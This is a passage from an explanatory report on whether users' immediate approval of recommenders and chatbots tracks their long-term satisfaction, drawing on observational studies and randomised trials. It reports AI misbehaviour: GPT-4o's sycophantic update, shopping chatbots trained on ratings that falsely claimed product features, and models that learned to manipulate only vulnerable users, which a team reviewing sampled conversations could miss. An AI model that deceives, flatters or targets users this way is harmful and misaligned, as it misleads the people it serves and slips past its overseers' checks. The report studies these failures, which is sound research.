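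One of Maystre and colleagues' main assumptions, which they acknowledge can be viewed as a surrogacy assumption, is that a recommendation matters in the long run through the person's relationship with the recommended show. Their model would therefore not account for a new habit that crowds out an old one. The logs can also mislead because someone who tries a show and keeps listening may have heard about it from a friend and would have found it anyway.

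An earlier experiment at Spotify suggests that such habits can be fragile. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that personalised podcast recommendations had large effects during the experiment, but that these shrank quickly afterwards and some disappeared. Spotify had briefly removed the shelf that displayed the podcasts, which may explain part of the drop. Maystre and colleagues themselves say that a first recommendation may be valuable only if the service later recommends the show again. An apparent habit in the logs may therefore depend on continued reminders from the service.

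### Checking observational methods against an experiment

We cannot infer from these successes how often logs are misleading, because companies have more reason to publish proxies that worked. A better check is to estimate an effect from observational data and compare it with the result of a long randomised experiment.

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising and kept them there for 21 months. The group with the most advertising heard more than twice as many advertisements as the group with the least. According to a seminar abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics (2019), listeners were three times as sensitive to the amount of advertising in the long run as a month-long experiment would have suggested.

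Sigerson and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that observational methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effects, and sometimes got the sign wrong. The analysts had used three common remedies for confounding, each of which could fail in ways that are easy to imagine.

- **Rich controls** compare listeners who match on many recorded characteristics. They cannot correct for a characteristic that nobody recorded.
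- **Fixed effects** compare each listener with the same listener at other times, which removes lasting differences between people. But someone who starts a long commute may both listen more and hear more advertisements from that month on.
- **Instrumental variables** rely on an outside influence on advertising, such as advertisers' budgets. But budgets may rise before Christmas, when people's listening also changes.

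A team that mines logs for a proxy faces the same kind of problem, because it wants to know how more diversity or quicker returns would affect later visits. Its problem may be even harder, because Pandora decides how much advertising to play, while people largely choose for themselves how many topics to explore, for reasons the logs don't record. The comparison shows that a long list of controls is a poor reason to trust a mined proxy, but it covers only one kind of change at one company, so we can't use it to estimate how often such proxies are wrong.

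### When a biased index is good enough

Some practitioners argue that a biased index can still lead to the right decisions. In Sigerson and colleagues' workshop, participants from two organisations said that, in A/B tests, effects on their observational indices correlated highly with effects on long-term outcomes, at least when judged by the resulting launch decisions.

The reply is sound for simple decisions. If an index overstates every effect threefold but always with the correct sign, a company that launches every change with a positive effect will make no mistakes. The size of an effect matters when a company has to weigh it against another effect. A month-long experiment at Pandora would have correctly shown that more advertising reduces listening, but a company that relied on its estimate of the reduction would have played too many advertisements.

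Training a system on an index also involves such a trade-off. Suppose one unit of diversity and one unit of quick returns each add 1 point of satisfaction, but an index estimated from the logs gives diversity 1 point and quick returns 3. The index correctly gives a positive score to a change that raises both by one unit. But if a policy can add either two units of diversity or one unit of quick returns, the index scores these options 2 and 3, so training will favor the quick returns, even though they add half as much satisfaction.

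The workshop participants also warned that companies have too few long experiments to detect many of the failures. If an index leads to the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, a company that checks it against ten long experiments has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of finding no wrong decisions.

### What people approve of in conversations with Claude

In chatbot logs, unlike viewing logs, people often explain what they believe and what they plan to do, and sometimes how it turned out. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and their collaborators used these explanations to study whether people approve of conversations that may harm them (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, calls a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with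 their values.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly classified the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds:

- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot could leave someone with false beliefs, for example by confirming that neighbours are spying on them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** someone hands moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking whether their partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
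- **Action distortion:** someone hands over decisions that depend on their values, for example by sending a partner messages that the chatbot wrote.

The study covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model discarded those with negligible risk, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential harm. For moderate and severe cases, the larger model also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as the user regretting a message or acting on a false belief. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases.

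Severe potential was most common for reality distortion, at 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. The model detected signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent. It detected no actual value judgement distortion in this sample.

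Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, to find out what users approved of. The table compares the share of thumbs-up with the average for all rated conversations.

| | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Above average | Above average |
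| Value judgement distortion | Above average | Well below average |
| Action distortion | Above average | Well below average |

People approved of conversations that could lead them to act against their values, voice judgements that were not their own, or believe something false. Approval was low once people had acted against their values or voiced such judgements, but those who had come to hold false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average.

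Part of this contrast comes from how the model detected each kind of harm. Signs of action and value judgement distortion often included regret, which leads people to give poor ratings. Signs of reality distortion included people thanking Claude for opening their eyes, and grateful people give good ratings. The figures therefore don't measure how everyone who suffered each kind of harm would rate the chatbot. People also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

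Asking users for ratings later, known as hindsight feedback, corrects a proxy only for the harms that people discover. Suppose a chatbot harms 100 people, and all of them give it a thumbs-up that day. Forty sent a message that damaged a friendship, and sixty came to believe a false story about a colleague. Six months later, the forty have realised their mistake and the sixty have not. If the company trains on the later ratings, it will discourage the advice that led to the messages but keep rewarding the conversations that created the false beliefs. To correct the harms that people don't discover, someone has to check the chatbot's claims against the facts.

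High approval does not necessarily mean that training will make the problem worse, because developers usually train on a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer, rather than directly on thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts that invited disempowering answers, drew 32 answers to each from Claude, and used an Anthropic preference model to pick the best. With this preference model, choosing from more answers did not substantially raise or lower the share of disempowering ones.

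Trends in the rated conversations are also hard to interpret. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. The models may have contributed, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about simple failures. If a better model eliminates those failures and the complaints stop, 20 of the remaining 600 conversations are disempowering, so the share rises from 2 to 3.3 per cent.

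### Companion users a year later

A single transcript cannot show how a person's life goes afterwards. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbot characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The survey measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed about themselves.

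People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and this sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Through sustained use, initial use one standard deviation above average was associated with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower. Initial use had no significant direct association with later well-being. People who used the chatbots more also spent less time with others in person. By the study's estimates, this accounted for roughly a quarter of the link between use and well-being at the second survey, and the rest of the link was not statistically significant.

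The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being all at once, so it is unclear which came first. People who had lost touch with friends may have turned to chatbots afterwards. Also, 63 per cent of participants dropped out, and those who stayed had been lighter users with lower well-being at the start. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but only the ones they had recorded.

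The study is therefore weak evidence that companion chatbots make people less happy, but better evidence against using retention as the measure of success. A company using that measure would have counted the people who used its chatbot intensively for a year as its most satisfied customers, though their well-being was, if anything, slightly lower than other people's.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

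On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used, after changing the rewards used to train it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

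Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering answer 6, while signals that favour agreeable answers give the candid answer 5 and the flattering answer 9.

| Weight on signals that favour agreeable answers | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

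If two changes each shift 20 per cent of the weight, the candid answer still scores higher with either change alone. A team that tests the changes separately will approve both, and the combined system will learn to flatter.

OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI normally judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the tests measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then score well in a test that uses the same kind of ratings.

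The main warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour felt slightly off but did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The case is limited evidence about long-term satisfaction. The two posts give no figures and describe no test that isolates the thumbs signal, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI withdrew the update after a few days, so nobody showed that users were less satisfied months later. The company judged the behaviour itself unacceptable, regardless of what users would have said about it later.

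In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help where flattery leads people to decisions they later regret, but less where it leaves them with false beliefs that they never question. In its second post, OpenAI added evaluations for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good. These checks can catch some of the harms that users do not notice, if the testers know what to look for.

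## Experiments with chatbots: immediate approval against later outcomes

The GPT-4o case did not show how months of flattery would have affected people, or how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up ratings. Experiments can address both questions. Researchers can train a model on approval alone and check whether its advice gets better or worse, and they can randomly assign people to different chatbots and follow them for several weeks.

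### A shopping assistant trained on ratings

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. Each customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and either buys one of three options or leaves without buying. The chatbot has a table of the products' prices and features. The customer cannot see the features and has to ask. The customer's utility, which serves as the true outcome, is

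- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, for buying a suitable one.

In one example, television A costs $1,860 and television C costs $1,438, and both have 8K resolution. Television B costs $1,010, but the table omits its resolution. If B lacks 8K, a customer gets a utility of 1 from buying C, 0.77 (1,438/1,860) from buying A, and −1 from buying B.

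Liang and colleagues first trained chatbots on the usual kind of feedback, in which a judge compares two conversations as soon as they end and training favours the one the judge prefers. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the judge. Satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell, because the chatbots learned to exaggerate good features and play down bad ones. For example, one chatbot told the customer that television B was the cheapest with 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

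The researchers then trained other models with hindsight feedback, in which the judge compared the conversations only after the customers found out whether their purchase met the requirement. A language model simulated these outcomes, so Liang and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to between −1 and 1.

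| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought something that failed their requirement, because only that result has a utility below zero. A team that chose between the three chatbots by their ratings would have picked the worst one. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses. They trained on the proxy and then measured the outcome, so the experiment tests the optimisation claim directly. In these settings, the claim is false for immediate ratings.

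The damage also depended on the training algorithm. The figures in the table come from PPO, in which the chatbot keeps generating new answers and a reward model scores them. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, utility under immediate feedback was −0.51. One plausible reason for the difference is that generating new answers gives the chatbot more chances to find ones the reward model overrates.

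Williams, Carroll and colleagues had earlier trained language models on feedback from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The models learned to manipulate users who were vulnerable to it and behaved normally with everyone else, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. A team that read a random sample of such a model's conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

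### What real shoppers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues also tested two of their chatbots on 200 people. Half used a model trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Each participant received a requirement for a purchase, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return their purchase.

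| Training feedback | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

An A/B test judged by immediate ratings would have found no difference between the chatbots, although one was far more useful than the other. The correlation between immediate ratings and utility also depended on how the chatbot was trained. Among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, those who gave higher immediate ratings had significantly higher utility. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation among users of the other chatbot (p = 0.47). If a team measured the correlation on a fairly honest chatbot and then trained on immediate ratings, the correlation could therefore no longer hold.

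The human study had only ten shopping scenarios, and the researchers generated the chatbots' replies in advance. It therefore sampled many people's reactions but few examples of each chatbot's behaviour, so the very small p-values (4 × 10⁻⁸ for utility) are less conclusive than they look. The purchases were also imaginary, and a typical participant finished in about five minutes. A study this short can easily produce disappointment with a television that has the wrong resolution, but it can't easily produce regret about a career decision.

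### Why hindsight changes the incentive

A person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out. Liang and colleagues define the foresight value as the utility the person expects, given what they believe after the conversation. They define the hindsight value as the utility expected according to a separate model of the world, which need not include information from the conversation.

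Suppose a customer is considering television B, which would give a utility of 1 if it had 8K resolution and −1 if it did not. If the customer believes with probability b that it does, then

foresight value = b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1.

An honest answer might leave b at 0.3, giving a foresight value of −0.4. A false assurance could raise b to 0.95 and the foresight value to 0.9. If B lacks 8K, its hindsight value is −1 whatever the chatbot said, so a lie that leads to the purchase no longer earns a reward.

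Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error from comparing two policies using only outcomes up to day N. If each day's benefit counts γ times as much as the previous day's, where γ is slightly less than 1, the error is at most a fraction γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference between the policies. With γ = 0.99, that fraction is 73 per cent after 30 days, 16 per cent after 180 days and 2.5 per cent after a year. A comparison based on only a month of outcomes could therefore still be badly wrong if the benefits last for years. The proof assumes that people's preferences stay the same, so it does not cover advice that changes what they want.

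### Can simulated outcomes replace real ones?

Waiting a year for each rating would make training too slow, and deliberately letting people suffer the results of bad advice would be unethical. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulator of outcomes is enough, because its errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes. Their test supports this, since utility was still positive when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes.

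But training can also reward a chatbot for errors in the simulator that the chatbot cannot influence. Suppose that apologising after a quarrel repairs 60 per cent of friendships and waiting repairs 40 per cent, but the simulator predicts 50 per cent for apologising and 70 per cent for waiting. A chatbot trained on the simulated outcomes will tell people who ask for advice to wait, and fewer friendships will recover. Training favours the advice that the simulator overrates, even if flattery and lying earn no extra reward. The shopping task hardly tests this problem, since the simulator only has to work out whether a product has a certain feature. Predicting a friend's reaction months later is much harder, and Liang and colleagues accept that complex situations would need more elaborate simulation.

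Hindsight can also be incomplete. In a failure case from the paper, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only A, and the customer bought it. Because the dishwasher met the requirement, the customer would be satisfied even afterwards, without learning that B offered the same feature for $180 less. Real people are usually in this position too, because they see the results only of the choice they made. In a variant they call oracle hindsight, Liang and colleagues could show the judge all three options, which no ordinary survey could do.

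The simulated judge is another possible source of error. The researchers compared it with people in ten scenarios, asking 30 people about each, and its preference matched the majority's every time. This is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 74 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of matching it in all ten.

The trained chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, were small, and much more capable models have replaced them. A newer model might be less likely to invent features at the start of training, or better at misleading people by the end. A better simulator should help, as Liang and colleagues expect, but these results are weak evidence about how a chatbot released in 2026 would respond to the same feedback.

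Real conversations offer a quicker form of hindsight. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the next message a person writes, which may reveal that the previous answer was wrong or ignored an instruction. The method compares how likely the model was to choose each piece of its answer before and after reading that message:

signal = log(probability with the follow-up) − log(probability without it).

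Suppose the model gave a word a probability of 0.4 when it answered and would give it 0.1 after reading the complaint. The signal is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely. This method uses real feedback and requires almost no extra resources, but it can only correct mistakes that people notice and mention before the conversation ends.

### Liking and wanting over a month

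Longer trials with real people avoid the need for a simulator. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two such trials, with 3,534 British adults in total. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

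All participants used a version of Llama-3.1-70B that the researchers had altered with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. Adding the vector made the chatbot more "relationship-seeking": it joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in a bond with the user. Subtracting the vector made it formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five steering strengths, from −1 to +1.

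Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether "liking", the pleasure people get from an experience, would diverge from "wanting", their desire to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. This matters for proxies because ratings mostly measure liking, while return visits and retention also reflect wanting. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

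| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first conversation | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended ("separation distress") | +6 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
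| Social health after a month | 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The early advantage in engagement shrank because people found the warmer chatbots less engaging over time and the colder ones more engaging. At that rate, it would have disappeared after about twelve more conversations, though the trend might also have levelled off. Helpfulness ratings were more stable, with no difference between the two styles throughout the month. A team designing a rating form could therefore ask "was this useful?", which may give a more lasting answer than "did you enjoy this?"

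This experiment tests the intervention claim because Kirk and colleagues randomly varied the chatbot and measured both early approval and later outcomes. Whether early approval tracked long-term satisfaction depends on how a team defines long-term satisfaction. If it means ratings after a month, early ratings got the direction of the effect right but overstated the benefit almost threefold. If it means well-being, higher approval brought no detectable gain. A company that cares about retention might count the warmer chatbots as a clear success, since people wanted more of them.

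In another part of the trial, the conversations people liked more at first turned out worse over the month. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some people to discuss personal and emotional subjects and others to discuss British politics. Participants initially found the emotional conversations more likeable, by 3.9 points, but over the month they rated them 4.3 points less helpful. The people who had discussed emotional subjects also ended up with slightly lower emotional health than those who had discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations).

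The trial does not test the optimisation claim, because none of its models had been trained on approval, but it suggests where such training might lead. People found moderately relationship-seeking chatbots the most engaging and also became most attached to them, while the most strongly relationship-seeking version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a relationship-seeking strength of 0.28, while engagement and attachment peaked at 0.5. A developer who selected models by how engaging people found them would therefore move towards the level that creates the most attachment and stop there.

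The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking faded. Separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, and it rose for the cold chatbots too. At the end, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, but the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. The researchers also classified 23 per cent of people as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, but random changes would produce about 25 per cent if the classification depended only on whether each score went up or down. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative, and implies about one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

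### Flattery that does not wear off

Asking for ratings later could correct a proxy that rewards superficial charms people tire of, but a trial suggests that this would not work for sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks.

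All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. The sycophantic one agreed with the user and supported their reasoning. Language models tend to be sycophantic by default, so the researchers had to run each of the neutral chatbot's replies through the model again to remove any remaining praise. They chose subjects where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

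People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful than the neutral one, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow its advice. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt less understood over time, especially with the warmer chatbots. Whether approval fades therefore seems to depend on what causes it.

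Meanwhile, users of the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their interactions with other people. Their satisfaction score was 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They did not spend less time with others. They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family.

This is a counterexample to the intervention claim, because a change that raised approval lowered something people value. However, the effect is small, and satisfaction with other people was an exploratory measure rather than one of the four main outcomes. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of those four: how well people felt others understood them, their intellectual humility, and their tendency to rate themselves above average. Emotional well-being did not differ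 either. The finding is plausible but needs another trial that makes satisfaction with other people its main outcome.

If the effect is real, hindsight feedback would miss this harm too, because someone who finds a friend's reaction a little less understanding than before has no obvious reason to blame a chatbot. To detect the effect, a company would have to ask people about other parts of their lives and compare randomly assigned groups.

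Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 other people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick a style is therefore unlikely to protect them from flattery, and a model trained on such choices would probably learn to flatter more. The researchers did not train such a model, so this too is indirect evidence about optimisation.

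### Trials that found no effect on loneliness or relationships

Other trials have tested whether using a chatbot changes people's social lives at all. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and checked screenshots to confirm that they did. Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. The Replika users had a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale in the first week), but not at the end.

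The trial is relevant to a team that uses time spent with a chatbot as its proxy. Three weeks of daily use produced no detectable social benefit or harm. But with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or larger. They would probably have missed an effect the size of the one in the sycophancy trial.

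Guingrich and Graziano's results are also a reason to be cautious about asking users whether a chatbot has helped them. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more positive effects on their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day. Their scores on an 18-question scale of social health showed no such relationship. They may have noticed benefits that the scale did not detect, or their fondness for the chatbot may have biased their answers.

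In a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different modes of interaction and types of conversation. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), the study's updated report found no significant effects of these assignments on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not randomise how much people used it.

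Fang and colleagues' trial thus provides evidence of very different quality on two claims. Its assignments test the intervention claim for particular features of a chatbot. The link between voluntary use and outcomes is evidence only about the correlation claim, and it counts against usage as a proxy because heavier users were doing worse. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether chatbot use in general helped or harmed people. The trial could also have missed modest effects. If its 981 participants had been split into only two equal groups, with no adjustment for their starting scores, it would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, and the chance would be lower with smaller groups.

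Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had college students exchange messages with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen person. 404 Media reported that only contact with another person had a significant effect on loneliness. Metko, who summarised the trial for the newsletter *BrainPost*, writes that chatbots may lift mood immediately but that human relationships are better for reducing loneliness over time. A rating given straight after a conversation would capture the lift in mood but miss whether loneliness fell over time. Both accounts are second-hand, and a significant effect in one group but not in the other does not prove that the two effects differ.

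### What a few weeks leave unknown

None of these experiments both trained a chatbot on people's approval and followed real users for months. Liang and colleagues trained on ratings but measured outcomes within minutes. The longer trials used prompts, steering vectors or an existing product. Their chatbots varied in ways the researchers had chosen, while training can produce behaviour nobody planned. The trials can show that approval and benefit sometimes diverge, but not how much training would widen the gap.

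The trials were also too short for their null results to rule out later effects. Emotional health may take longer than a month to change, and an effect too small to detect after four weeks could accumulate over a year or fade as people adjust. Kirk and colleagues' confidence interval excludes average effects on emotional health larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction after a month. But the trial could still have missed severe harm to a small minority, or a slight effect on everyone that would matter for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

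Participants also had less freedom than ordinary users, because the researchers set how often and roughly how long they talked. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots also kept no memory of earlier conversations. Outside a trial, people who dislike a chatbot can leave, and those who become attached to one can talk to it for hours. About a quarter of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed a second time had stopped using chatbots altogether. A trial that pays people to continue measures the average effect of an assigned amount of use, whereas the harm or benefit from a real service depends on who chooses to stay and how much they use it.

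## Testing the assumptions and stress-testing a proxy

A team that wants to use a proxy before long trials are available can still run tests that a bad proxy is likely to fail. Some tests check the causal assumptions against old experiments, and others train a policy on the proxy to see what goes wrong.

### Predicting a result that is already known

A backtest applies a proxy to an old experiment whose long-term result the team already has.

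1. Choose a long experiment and set its late outcomes aside.
2. Fit the index on other data, and write down how large an error would count as failure.
3. Predict the long-term effect from the earliest data, then from progressively longer periods.
4. Compare each prediction with the real effect.

Athey and colleagues tested a proxy using the GAIN job-training trial, where six quarters of data were enough to predict the nine-year effect on employment. They ran the same test on earnings, which the programme raised by $249 a quarter (standard error $84).

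| Quarters of early data | Average effect on earnings so far | Index prediction | Error of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $122 | $42 | −$207 |
| 3 | $261 | $154 | −$95 |
| 6 | $327 | $239 | −$10 |
| 12 | $354 | $249 | $0 |
| 36 | $249 | $211 | −$38 |

In the last row, the index uses all 36 quarters, so there is nothing left to predict and it should reproduce the trial's result, but it is $38 too low. The perfect match at 12 quarters is therefore probably partly luck.

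A backtest can also be too easy to pass. The measured effect on employment was 6.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 9. The three-quarter prediction of 4.2 falls inside that interval even though it is a third too low. A team that only tests whether the prediction differs significantly from the result will accept large errors whenever the long experiment is small.

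Because the GAIN data are complete, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions directly. For surrogacy, they checked whether the training still predicted employment among people with the same surrogates and starting characteristics. With surrogates from one quarter, it predicted a 5.2-point gap in employment. With six quarters, the gap was 0.4 points and not significant. For comparability, they checked whether similar people had the same later employment in Riverside as at the other sites. Employment was lower in Riverside by 1.1 points with six quarters of surrogates and by 1.5 points with twelve. Both gaps were clearly significant, so comparability failed at the same horizons where the predictions were good.

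This can happen because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when the team subtracts one arm from the other. In the next programme, the gap may not cancel out. If it were larger among people with high early earnings, the index would give a wrong estimate of the effect of any programme that raised early earnings.

A team without a finished long experiment can first check whether its index predicts an intermediate outcome, as Athey and colleagues also suggest. For example, it can use week 2 data to predict results at week 8. If the index fails at eight weeks, there is little reason to trust it at six months.

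Passing a test supports the proxy only for the kind of change and the population tested. The World Bank's blog Development Impact accepts that the GAIN relation carried over between Californian cities, but expresses more concern about combining a training experiment in Guatemala with employment records from Mexico. A recommender requires a similar extrapolation when its new policy belongs to a different class from those in its old experiments.

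### How wrong the assumptions would have to be

Sensitivity analysis asks how badly an assumption must fail before the conclusion changes. Take the streaming service whose index predicted a gain of 4 points from 2 extra hours of viewing. Let Δ be the difference in satisfaction between people in the new and old arms who have the same surrogates and characteristics. Surrogacy says that Δ is zero. If it isn't, but comparability holds, Athey and colleagues show that

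true effect − predicted effect = average of Δ × p(s,x)(1 − p(s,x)) / [p(x)(1 − p(x))].

p(x) is the chance that someone with characteristics x is in the new arm, and p(s,x) is that chance given their surrogates s as well. If we can almost tell from the surrogates which arm a person is in, p(s,x) is close to 0 or 1 and the error is small.

This is less reassuring for a new policy than it looks, because nobody in the historical data has used the policy. When surrogacy fails, comparability therefore usually fails too. If the historical relation matches the old arm, the errors from these two failures add up to the average Δ among people who get the new policy, however informative the surrogates are. In the example of upsetting programmes, Δ was −6 and the prediction was 6 points too high. The tipping point for a predicted gain of 4 is therefore an average Δ of −4.

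The same tipping point applies to a hidden confounder. In the free-time example, people in the new arm had 2 fewer free hours than people in the old arm who watched equally long. Each free hour was worth 3 points, so Δ was again −6. The predicted gain would have had the wrong sign whenever a free hour was worth more than 2 points. To judge whether that is plausible, the service could leave out a characteristic it does record, such as earlier viewing, and see how far the estimate shifts. If it shifts by only 1 point, a hidden cause would have to matter four times as much to cancel the predicted gain.

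Errors in the historical relation alone do less damage. If surrogacy holds and the relation is wrong by at most c points at any value of the surrogates, the error in the predicted effect is at most

c × average of |p(s,x) − p(x)| / [p(x)(1 − p(x))].

Suppose half the members are in each arm and viewing hours follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 hours. A shift of 2 hours then makes the multiplier 0.32. If the historical relation were wrong by 5 points, the predicted effect would be wrong by at most 1.6 points. Errors would have to reach almost 13 points, arranged in the worst possible way, to cancel the gain of 4 points.

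Choosing a limit for Δ or c is difficult, but without one the GAIN data barely narrow the range of possible effects. Using six quarters of surrogates, Athey and colleagues could only place the effect on employment between −18.6 and +12.4 points when they dropped surrogacy, and between −7.6 and +19.4 when they dropped comparability instead. If the outcome had no upper or lower limit, they could not have ruled out any value. A team can base its limit on how far predictions missed in past long experiments. But those experiments tested ordinary changes, and predictions may miss by more for a policy that training selected for its high score.

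### Whether different surrogates agree

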